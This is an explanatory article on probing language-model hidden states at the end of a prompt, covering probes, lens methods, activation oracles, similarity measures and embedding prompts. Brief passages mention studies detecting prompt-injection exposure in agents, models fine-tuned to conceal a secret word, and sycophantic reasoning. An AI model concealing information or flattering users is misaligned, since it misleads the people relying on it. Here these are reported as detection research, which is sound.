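# Probing the intermediate layers of language models at the end of a prompt

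## How a language model turns a prompt into hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make the prediction, it computes many vectors (lists of numbers) whose meanings nobody assigned in advance. Probing is the practice of recording some of these vectors and training a small classifier on them to find out what information they hold, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a statement is true. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to reply, and many researchers record at its end, in a layer somewhere in the middle of the network. The reasons for this choice, and the ways it can go wrong, depend roughly on how the network moves information around.

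The running example is an invented data set of 1,000 restaurant reviews, 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable. A researcher adds the phrase "Overall, the meal was" to the end of each review. For one unfavourable review, the model receives "Soup arrived cold. Overall, the meal was". The researcher wants to know whether the model's vectors indicate if the review was favourable or unfavourable.

### From tokens to a grid of vectors

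The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Suppose the tokenizer produces nine: "Soup", "arrived", "cold", the full stop, "Overall", the comma, "the", "meal" and "was". The model then looks up each token's vector in the embedding matrix, a large table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. At this stage, "cold" has the same vector whether it describes soup or beer.

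What happens next depends on the architecture. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard one, behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the design of its later systems. Such a model is a stack of layers that all have the same structure. Each layer changes every token's vector twice. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward step (two matrices with a non-linear function between them) processes the result at each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole update in one line, which in the notation used from here on reads:

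h(l, t) = h(l − 1, t) + a(l, t) + f(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state, the vector for token position t after layer l, and h(0, t) is the embedding. The attention step adds a(l, t), and the feed-forward step adds f(l, t). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that applying the formula repeatedly gives the hidden state after any layer as the embedding plus the sum of every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Information that an early layer adds therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, which is one reason to expect probes on neighbouring layers to give similar results.

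The attention step deserves a closer look, because it is the only route by which information passes from one token to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the computation. Each layer has a number of attention heads working in parallel. For token t, a head compares h(l − 1, t) with the vector of every token j up to and including t, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. Its output is a weighted sum:

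head output at t = Σ α(t, j) · h(l − 1, j) · W, summed over all j ≤ t

The α(t, j) are the weights, and W is a matrix that the model learned in training. At the position of "cold", a head might put most of its weight on "Soup" and so add information about soup to the vector for "cold". The sum of all the heads' outputs is a(l, t).

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model begins its reply using only the prediction at the last prompt token, here "was". The next token might be "disappointing". The model adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the token after that.

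The hidden states form a grid, with one row for each layer and one column for each token. For a model with 32 layers:

| | Soup | arrived | cold | … | meal | was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 32 | h(32, 1) | h(32, 2) | h(32, 3) | … | h(32, 8) | h(32, 9) |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| After layer 16 | h(16, 1) | h(16, 2) | h(16, 3) | … | h(16, 8) | h(16, 9) |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
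| After layer 1 | h(1, 1) | h(1, 2) | h(1, 3) | … | h(1, 8) | h(1, 9) |
| Embedding | h(0, 1) | h(0, 2) | h(0, 3) | … | h(0, 8) | h(0, 9) |

With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a common size, the grid for this nine-token prompt holds about 1.2 million numbers across 32 layers. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes a data set that stores the hidden states from every layer for 96 generated tokens, which takes about 25 megabytes per reply.

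Most probe studies keep much less. A researcher who wants a single cell, say the last prompt token after layer 16, runs the model on all 1,000 reviews and saves that one vector each time. This gives a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a list of 1,000 labels. The researcher then trains a probe on this data and tests it on reviews held back from training. To study the whole column of cells for the last prompt token, the researcher repeats this for each of the 32 layers, with a separate probe for each, and plots how well the label can be recovered at each depth.

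### What each position can draw on

The condition j ≤ t in the attention formula is called causal masking. It is needed because the model predicts the next token at every position at once during training, and a head that could attend to later positions would copy that token from the input.

The hidden states for "arrived" are the same at every layer in "Soup arrived cold" and "Soup arrived steaming", because the differing word comes later. No probe at that position could tell the two reviews apart. The whole review is first available at the full stop, and the whole prompt is first available at "was", the last position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) concludes that the last position is the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

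The hidden state at "was" can draw on the whole review, but it may not hold the review's content. An attention head can give the word "cold" a weight close to zero, and the model need not carry a summary of the review forward to "was". Whether it does is an empirical question. A later section covers how researchers choose the position in practice.

The information available at the last token also depends on the layer. At layer 0, that token's vector is just the embedding of "was", which is identical for all 1,000 reviews, so a probe there must perform at chance. (GPT-2 and some other older models add a position vector to the embedding, which can leak the length of the review.) Running the probe at layer 0 is therefore an easy check on the whole pipeline, because success there means there is a mistake in the data or the code. In layer 1, attention at "was" can draw only on the embeddings of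 the earlier words. From layer 2 on, it can draw on vectors that already carry some context, such as a vector for "cold" that includes information from "Soup". No other token in the prompt can use what the final layer adds at "cold", because no further attention step follows.

### What a chat template adds

With chat models, the prompt usually continues past the end of the researcher's text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library many researchers use to run open models, explains that a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens. Software turns a conversation into one sequence by wrapping each message in fixed markers, and the pattern of markers is called the chat template.

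Suppose the review is sent to one of the Qwen chat models as a user's message. After "was", the template adds a marker for the end of the message, a line break, a marker for the start of a new message, the word "assistant" and another line break. The last prompt token is now a line break, and "was" is several positions earlier. The library's add_generation_prompt setting controls whether the template includes the opening of the assistant's turn. With the setting off, the sequence ends after the user's message, and the model may continue that message instead of answering it.

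Other models, even closely related ones, do this differently. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B opens each turn with a marker for the speaker. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) compares two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. QwQ's prompt always ends by opening a section for reasoning. Qwen-3 lets users turn reasoning off, in which case the template appends an empty, closed reasoning section. This setting therefore changes the last prompt token and the tokens just before it.

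For this reason, some researchers define the position they probe relative to the template. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which studies attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, takes the hidden state at what it calls the post-assistant token, whose position varies from model to model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) instead used raw text with no template, so that a base model and the chat model built on it would receive exactly the same tokens. As a result, the chat models ran outside the format their developers trained them on.

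Because of causal masking, these additions affect only the hidden states at their own positions and later ones. Markers after the review therefore don't change the hidden states at "was". The default system message that Qwen-2.5's template inserts before the review does change them, as does the duplicate start token that some tokenizers add when a researcher formats the text and then tokenizes it.

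### Where extractions silently differ

Two researchers can both report "layer 16, last token" and mean different vectors. Neither will get an error message.

Layer numbering is the usual source of confusion. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the library returns one hidden state for the embeddings and one for each layer, so a 32-layer model yields 33 entries, and entry 0 has not been through any layer. Tsatsos drops entry 0 and counts the remaining layers from zero, so "layer 17" in that paper is the output of the eighteenth layer, h(18, t) in the notation used here. An error of one layer probably does little harm in the middle of a network, but at the bottom it can mean the difference between a bare embedding and a vector with context. Layer 20 of one model need not correspond to layer 20 of a model with a different depth, so *STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling the values that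 models express, reports depth as a normalised position in the stack.

Modern transformers rescale the input to each attention and feed-forward step, but they don't rescale the running sum until after the last layer, when a final normalisation prepares it for the unembedding matrix. The writer of a forum question, *Last layer hidden state*, had 13 entries from GPT-2's 12 layers and could not tell whether the last entry in the library's list came before or after this normalisation. Tsatsos checked the library's source code and found that in the Qwen2 and Llama implementations the last entry comes after it and all the others before. A sudden jump at the end of a layer curve may therefore reflect the rescaling rather than what the final layer computes. *STONIC* avoids the ambiguity by storing the output of the last layer and the output of the normalisation separately.

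Padding affects which token is in the last position. Models process prompts in batches, and software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens to a common length. If the filler goes on the right, the last position of a short prompt is filler. Tsatsos pads on the left and averages over the final eight tokens instead of keeping one, so "the end of the prompt" can also mean several tokens. It is also easy to take the hidden state of the first reply token by mistake. The model predicts that token from the hidden state at the last prompt token, and the reply token, once chosen, gets its own hidden states. In the forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a commenter compared the two kinds of state in a small Qwen model and found them only moderately similar.

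### Scores and interventions

A probe for the restaurant reviews gives higher scores to the reviews it rates as more favourable. The usual measure of its performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen favourable review scores above a randomly chosen unfavourable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Scoring all 1,000 reviews gives 250,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the favourable review scores higher in 225,000 of them.

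AUROC does not rise evenly with the separation between two groups. Tsatsos shows that if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98, so small differences near the top can reflect large differences in separation. AUROC also does not depend on where one draws the line between "favourable" and "unfavourable", but a probe used as a filter needs such a threshold. The threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe requests in one data set caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic requests in another, depending on the model, although the AUROC on the second set ranged from 0.67 to 0.84.

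A good score shows that a probe can recover the label from the hidden states. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers intervene in the computation. In steering, they add a direction, a vector along which some property varies, to the hidden states during a run and check whether the output changes. In patching, they replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding hidden state from another. For example, they could replace the last prompt token's state in a run on a glowing review with h(16, 9) from the cold-soup prompt, then check whether the output now describes the meal as disappointing.

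Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, changed the hidden state at the last prompt token in two ways. They gave models the same texts under two instructions, for example to name the topic and to name the emotion. Adding one fixed vector, the average difference between the hidden states under the two instructions, moved the answers partway towards the second task. They also patched in the hidden state from the run with the second instruction, as a reference for how much any replacement at a single layer could achieve. The earlier tokens still belonged to the first prompt, and the layers above the patch could still use them.

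## Ways of reading a hidden state

The hidden state at "was" after layer 16 is a list of 4,096 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the soup was cold. A readout is any procedure that turns hidden states into a statement about what they contain. Every readout also uses something other than the hidden states, such as labels, the model's vocabulary or a second language model, and part of the result can come from that source.

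### Probes and mean differences

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. For the restaurant reviews:

P(favourable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of 4,096 weights, b is a constant, and w · h is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching entry of h. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b so that the formula gives values near 1 for favourable reviews and near 0 for unfavourable ones.

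In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed such probes for image classifiers, using a version of the formula that handles any number of classes. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block, rarely rising along the way.

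A good score means that a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers predicts the label on new examples. Testing on new examples matters because a linear probe with 4,096 weights and 800 training reviews can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Control tasks, described later, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A good score does not show that the model's training produced the information. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, its random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%.

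A simpler readout needs no training. The researcher averages the hidden states of the favourable reviews, does the same for the unfavourable ones and subtracts:

d = mean of h over favourable reviews − mean of h over unfavourable reviews

The score of a new review is d · h. One might expect the probe's w to point the same way as d. Often it doesn't, and a hidden state with only two coordinates is enough to show why. Let s be 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one, and let n be noise that has nothing to do with the verdict. Suppose that:

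first coordinate = s + n

second coordinate = n

The noise has the same average in both groups, so the mean difference is (1, 0). The second coordinate alone gives no information about the verdict, but it contains the noise, so subtracting it from the first coordinate leaves exactly s. The best classifier therefore has weights proportional to (1, −1). If n follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the mean difference separates the groups by one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76, while the probe reaches 1.0.

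So a large probe weight on a coordinate is not evidence that the coordinate holds information about the label, because the coordinate may only help cancel noise. The mean difference shows where the groups differ on average, but it can understate how well a linear readout could separate them. The two directions agree when, for example, the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally noisy. The choice of direction also matters for steering, because adding (1, −1) to a hidden state would also change the coordinate unrelated to the verdict.

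### Reading through the model's own vocabulary

The logit lens takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and puts it straight through the model's final rescaling and unembedding:

logit lens = softmax(U · norm(h))

U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling. The result is a probability for each token in the vocabulary, as if the remaining layers did not exist. For h(16, 9) in the cold-soup prompt, "terrible" might be among the most probable tokens. The logit lens needs no labels and no training, so a clear positive result can't be something a probe learned during training. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the method assumes that layer 16 uses the same coordinates as the last layer and misses information that has little effect on the token scores.

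The tuned lens allows for coordinates that change with depth. For each layer, researchers train a linear map, plus a constant, and apply it to the hidden state before the unembedding. They train the map so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) points out that a map trained this way favours the eventual output over intermediate values that the model computes on the way to it.

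The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces, uses a map that researchers measure instead of training. They work out how a small change to a hidden state changes the final-layer hidden states at the same position and at later ones. They then average the resulting matrices of derivatives over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

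The readout is softmax(U · norm(J(l) · h)). Its top tokens are words that the hidden state makes more likely on average, now or later in the text, so they need not match the model's next word. The results were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version has one direction per vocabulary token, so it leaves out concepts that take several tokens to write.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, applied the logit lens and linear probes to the same hidden states. They trained a small transformer on two-step arithmetic, with six extra positions where it could compute before answering. At these positions, the logit lens gave the true intermediate value an average probability of between 0.36 and 0.71, while the probes' confidence in it approached 1. The probes had an advantage because they were trained to predict that value. Liang and Pan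 then corrupted an input that the intermediate value depends on and patched in hidden states from a correct run. Patching the first two positions often restored the right answer, but patching later positions never did, even though the value could still be read there with both methods.

### Answers in words

A single token can describe only a little of a hidden state, so Patchscopes use a language model to produce a longer description. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. The researcher saves a hidden state from a source prompt, then runs a model on a second text, the inspection prompt, which contains a placeholder. During this run, the saved state replaces the hidden state at the placeholder. The researcher has to choose the inspection prompt, the model that processes it, the placeholder's position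 and the layer that receives the saved state. The researcher may also use a mapping to convert the state from one model's coordinates to another's.

In one example, Hussein and colleagues used a source prompt containing "Diana, Princess of Wales" and took the state at "Wales" from each layer of a 40-layer model. The inspection prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x", where the state is patched in, so the model continues by describing whatever that state represents. For entities like this one, the descriptions typically became accurate within the first 20 layers. They also used inspection prompts designed to elicit one attribute, such as the largest city of Spain. On seven of eight such tasks, Patchscopes did better than trained probes in the early layers, though on four of the eight the probes did better in some later layers.

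Later methods train the reader. LatentQA is the task of answering open questions about hidden states, and its 2024 data set supplies questions and answers for the training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to get a general-purpose reader. An activation oracle is a copy of the language model, fine-tuned to take hidden states as input along with text. Its prompt might consist of a layer number, a few placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the second layer, the software adds a saved vector v to the oracle's own hidden state h at each placeholder:

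h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The bars stand for length, so the added vector always has the same length as h. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples, including yes-or-no classification, predicting neighbouring tokens and questions about system prompts. They then tested it on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

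The secret word was not in the prompt, so this test is stricter than most. If a hidden state carries only the word "Spain", a model reading it can still answer "Madrid" from its own knowledge of geography. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by giving Llama-3.1-8B the source text and the question but no hidden states. It averaged 64% over six categories of fact, the same as a decoder trained on LatentQA data, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. The Patchscopes score uses a generous rule that counts an answer as correct if it appears for any of the layers that can receive the patch. With one source layer and one receiving layer, its accuracy on countries' currencies fell from 31% to 9%.

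Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the source text from the hidden states. Answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as the decoder's in most categories. Where the reader knew things that the model under study did not, it tended to make up answers from its own knowledge. A correct answer is therefore good evidence about the hidden state only if the reader could not have worked it out from the text. Karvonen and colleagues ran a test that met this condition, using models fine-tuned on the biographies of invented people. From a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the attributes, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader.

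Wrong answers are hard to interpret too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a hidden state contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words. For example, in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), an oracle asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. When asked why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the oracle did better with more positions, averaging 1.26 points out of 5 from the last token's hidden state alone and 2.10 from the last 50 tokens.

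In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a hidden state in words and a second model to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training checks the descriptions by minimising the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. The rebuilt vectors account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states, so the descriptions must carry a good deal of information, but individual claims in them can still be false. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

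### Comparing hidden states with one another

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether two reviews produce similar hidden states at "was". The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

A few very large coordinates can make cosine similarity nearly useless. Suppose that 4,095 of the 4,096 coordinates are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the remaining coordinate is 200 in every hidden state. For two unrelated hidden states u and v, the products of the ordinary coordinates roughly cancel, but the large coordinate adds 200 × 200 = 40,000 to u · v. The squared length of each vector is about 44,095, so the cosine is about 0.91. Even if every ordinary coordinate of v were the negative of the corresponding coordinate of u, the cosine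 would still be about 0.81.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, addressed a more general form of this problem. Hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, so directions that all of them share can dominate the cosine. Before comparing the hidden states of 5,000 nouns, they subtracted the average from each. In the example above, this would remove the large coordinate. If that coordinate varied from text to text, subtracting the average would leave the variation, and a researcher would have to rescale each coordinate or drop the large one. Subtracting the average is especially advisable for prompts with a fixed ending, because the hidden states at "was" share whatever the model stores for that word in that phrase.

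Comparing two layers or two models requires a different method, because coordinate 7 in one need not correspond to coordinate 7 in the other. Schiekiera and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which computes the similarity of many pairs of items in each space and then correlates the two lists. They compared eight models' hidden states with the models' judgements of which words belong together. When a model had to pick the two most related words from 16 candidates, its choices matched its hidden states better than its free associations did.

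Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares patterns of similarity. Let X be a table with one review per row that holds the hidden states from one layer, and let Y hold those from another layer in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher computes:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is linear CKA, and other versions replace the products between rows with another similarity measure. CKA is 1 if one table is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

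Columns with a large variance dominate CKA, much as large coordinates dominate the cosine. CKA is also too high when there are few examples. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with n rows and p columns, it is about p / (n + p), which is 0.80 for 1,000 reviews and 4,096 coordinates. The bias is usually smaller for real hidden states because their coordinates are correlated, and it can be estimated by shuffling the rows of one table and recomputing CKA. A score well above this estimate means that the two layers arrange the reviews in a similar way, possibly by length.

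### Decoding arithmetic from a row of dots

Brauer and colleagues combined a vocabulary readout with a verbal one. They asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as what the atomic numbers of two elements add up to, and told them to reply with just the answer. Between the question and the word "Answer:" they placed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% when it had to add a given number to a fact from memory.

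Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at the filler positions, in the upper half of the layers, to find out what the models computed there. They subtracted each token's average probability across examples to remove tokens that always score high, then summed the remainders over positions and layers. They gave the top 50 tokens to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw neither the question nor the answer, and asked it to guess what the first model was working on. For sums of two atomic numbers that DeepSeek got right, the two highest-ranked numbers on the list were the correct ones in 35% of cases, and the judge named both in 82%.

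Part of this improvement comes from the judge's knowledge of chemistry. One list contained the Chinese word for boron, the word "Neptune" and the numbers 93 and 5, which are the atomic numbers of neptunium and boron. The judge's accuracy dropped to 36% when the researchers removed everything except numbers from the lists, and to 39% when they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects among candidates on the list rather than generating them. But a judge that only selected would have scored close to zero in the second test, so it probably generates some answers too. On systems of equations with nonsense variable names, where no words could help, the judge barely improved on the direct reading (82.6% against 82.1%).

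The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. In another task, the hidden value was a city's name. When the instructions specified a city instead of just a "thing", accuracy rose by up to 11 percentage points for Sonnet and up to 13 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Even the neutral instructions for the sums specified two numbers. Whoever writes the instructions therefore supplies part of the result, as does whoever chooses the labels for a probe. But accuracy fell to about 1% when the judge received the list from a different example, so most of the result still came from the hidden states.

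High scores in the direct reading also need careful interpretation. With ten dots, both atomic numbers appeared in it more often when DeepSeek's answer was wrong (55%) than when it was right (34%). When the answer was wrong, the sum was almost absent from the list, so it did not displace the two numbers from the top places. The content of the filler positions does affect the answer, though. In the task with one remembered fact and 100 dots, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored vectors through which later tokens attend to the filler with those from another run. The other run's answer moved from about rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens and became the output in 13% of pairs.

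### What "represented" can mean

When one of these readouts succeeds, researchers often write that the model represents the property in question. In the weakest sense, this means that some procedure, however complicated, can recover the property from the hidden states. Alain and Bengio explain why this is a low bar. If a network computes Y from X and then Z from Y, the data processing inequality holds:

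I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The positions of a layer, taken together, therefore cannot contain information about the prompt that the layer below lacked. A single position can gain information with depth, as "was" does when attention brings in the rest of the review, but the embeddings of the whole review already contain everything the prompt says about the meal. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but nobody could read it quickly enough to recognize the lion and escape.

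Linear decodability is a stronger condition than decodability in general. Suppose a model stored a review's verdict in two coordinates, which had the same sign for favourable reviews and opposite signs for unfavourable ones. A small neural network could recover the verdict perfectly, but a linear probe would do no better than chance if all four combinations of signs were equally common. Linear decodability matters because attention and feed-forward steps start by multiplying the rescaled hidden state by matrices, so they can pick out linearly stored information directly, though a successful linear probe doesn't show that they do.

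The narrowest sense requires that the model's own output layer can decode the property. The logit lens scores "good" above "bad" when (u_good − u_bad) · norm(h) is positive, where h is the hidden state and u_good and u_bad are the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. This expression is a weighted sum of the entries of the rescaled hidden state, like a linear probe whose weights come from the model's vocabulary rather than from labelled reviews. A trained probe can also use a direction that predicts the verdict but barely changes the score of any relevant word, so it may succeed at layer 16 where the logit lens fails, and both results can be correct.

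## Choosing the token to read, and prompts that gather meaning in the last one

Most of the readouts above start from one vector per text, but the model produces a hidden state for every token in every layer. Pooling reduces these to one vector. For the review "Soup arrived cold.", researchers can keep the hidden state at the last token, the full stop, or average the hidden states of all the tokens. They can also add a closing phrase such as "Overall, the meal was" and keep the hidden state at its last token, or let the model write a reply and average the hidden states of the tokens it generates.

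Much of the evidence comes from research on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts and are used to search or sort them. The usual test uses pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Researchers compute the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors, then the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the ratings, which depends only on how the two rank the pairs. Unless noted otherwise, the similarity scores below are these correlations, averaged over the same seven data sets and multiplied by 100. The test involves no probe, so a high score can't come from a probe's own learning. A low score is harder to interpret because a few large coordinates can easily dominate the cosine.

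### The text's own tokens

The two simplest options are to average over a text's tokens or to read only its last token, and neither does well on this test. In *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured 49.69 for the average and 46.22 for the last token with OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022. In *ReverseEOL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) give 47.06 and 31.88 for LLaMA2-7B.

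The last token can draw on the whole text, but the model uses its hidden state to predict what comes next. After "Soup arrived cold." the next word starts a new sentence, and "The" would fit after almost any review. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) checked whether Mistral-7B's vectors placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with a different meaning. Last-token vectors did well on the original sentences, but poorly after the researchers appended one random token to each.

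Causal masking causes a problem when hidden states are averaged across tokens, because each token's state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. Springer and colleagues compare "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The hidden states at "She", "loves" and "summer" are the same in both, so an average that includes them makes the sentences look more alike than they are.

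A trained probe may suffer less from these problems. Springer and colleagues also compared averaging with the last token on tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). On the search tasks, which rely on similarity between vectors, averaging scored 20.35 and the last token 2.60. On the classification tasks, which train a classifier on the vectors, both scored 58.2. So the last token can work as well as the average for a trained classifier, even where its cosine similarities are nearly useless.

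### From BERT's mask to "in one word"

The practice of reading a special token goes back to BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT has no causal mask, so every token can attend to the whole text. Its input starts with a token named CLS, which stands for no word and gives classifiers a fixed position to read. During training, a token named MASK replaced some of the words, and the model had to predict them. In 2022 a method named PromptBERT put the mask to a new use:

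This sentence: "Soup arrived cold." means MASK.

The hidden state at the mask served as the vector for the sentence. This scored 67.85, against 52.57 for averaging BERT's tokens.

Jiang and colleagues adapted the template to decoder-only models in a paper first posted in 2023. These models have no mask token, so the prompt stops after "means" and the researcher reads the hidden state there. On OPT-6.7B the score rose to 59.14, still below that of BERT, which is about sixty times smaller.

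To find out what was missing, they went back to BERT and deleted the full stop after the mask. BERT's score on one development set fell from 73.44 to 33.89. Jiang and colleagues explain that the full stop had forced BERT to express the meaning in a single word. Without it, the mask could be the start of a long explanation. OPT is always in that situation, since nothing follows "means". They therefore stated the limit in the prompt and named the method PromptEOL, for "explicit one-word limitation":

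This sentence: "Soup arrived cold." means in one word: "

The last token is now the opening quotation mark, and its hidden state is the vector. This scored 72.10 on OPT-6.7B. For a sentence about a jockey riding a horse, the word whose vector best matched the hidden state was "Equestrian", but it was "The" when the prompt left out "in one word".

The jockey example supports their account, but the BERT result has another possible explanation. Most texts end in punctuation, so once the full stop is removed, BERT probably expects the mask to hide a full stop, whatever the sentence means. Under either explanation, the hidden state mainly reflects the token the model expects in that position, and the template determines how much of the text's meaning that token has to convey.

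Adding one worked example before the text raised the score to 79.08. Jiang and colleagues had 400 candidate examples. Half paired a dictionary definition with the word it defines, and half paired a sentence with a one-word summary from ChatGPT. For each model they kept the example that gave the best agreement with human ratings on a development set, so this gain relies on labelled data. Using a larger model did not help much. Without an example, OPT scored 73.18 with 1.3 billion parameters and 68.84 with 66 billion. These models are now of historical interest, but PromptEOL was still a standard baseline in 2026.

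### Repairs for causal masking

With PromptEOL, the hidden state at the quotation mark can draw on the whole review, but the one at "Soup" still contains nothing about "cold". Simply removing the causal mask to fix this makes the results worse, because the model was trained with it. Fu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried this on LLaMA2-7B in *Token Prepending*, and one variant cut the score from 76.86 to 53.06.

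Springer and colleagues instead give the model the text twice and average over the second copy, a method they call echo embeddings. In "Soup arrived cold. Soup arrived cold.", the second "Soup" can attend to the first "cold". To check that information from later words reaches earlier positions this way, they took sentences with the same first half and averaged only over that half. The resulting vectors would be identical if the model saw each sentence only once, but in the second copy they were usually more similar when the rest of the sentences also agreed in meaning.

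Across the MTEB tasks tested, echo embeddings raised Mistral-7B's average score from 45.88 to 55.07, about the same as the one-word prompt's 54.96. Repetition helped much less when the embedding came from the last token alone (32.52 to 36.60), so most of the benefit depends on averaging over tokens. Echo embeddings were also less sensitive to exact wording than the one-word prompt, but they double the length of the input.

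Token Prepending needs only one extra token. Fu and colleagues insert a placeholder before the text in the PromptEOL template. After each of the first few layers, the software overwrites the placeholder's hidden state with that of the last prompt token:

h(l, p) ← h(l, n)

Here p is the position of the placeholder and n is the position of the last prompt token. In the next layer, "Soup" can attend to a vector that already contains information from "cold". After layer 8, the copying stops and the model runs normally.

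On LLaMA2-7B the score rose from 70.03 to 77.19, but the first figure comes from the last layer and the second from layer 27 of 32. Earlier layers often give better scores, for reasons a later section explains. Lin and colleagues measured PromptEOL at layer 27 without prepending, so the gain from changing layers can be separated from the gain from prepending. Fu and colleagues also tried putting the placeholder after the text, where none of the text's tokens can attend to it.

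| PromptEOL on LLaMA2-7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Last layer, no placeholder | 70.03 |
| Layer 27, no placeholder | 74.88 |
| Layer 27, placeholder after the text | 75.54 |
| Layer 27, placeholder before the text | 77.19 |

The change of layer accounts for 4.85 of the 7.16 points. Another 0.66 points appear even when the text's tokens can't use the placeholder, which leaves 1.65 for the repair of causal masking. The second row comes from a different group's experiments, so the smaller differences are rough estimates. But other prompts also suggest that the repair contributes little. With one that begins "After thinking step by step", moving the placeholder from before the text to after it lowered the score by 0.10 points.

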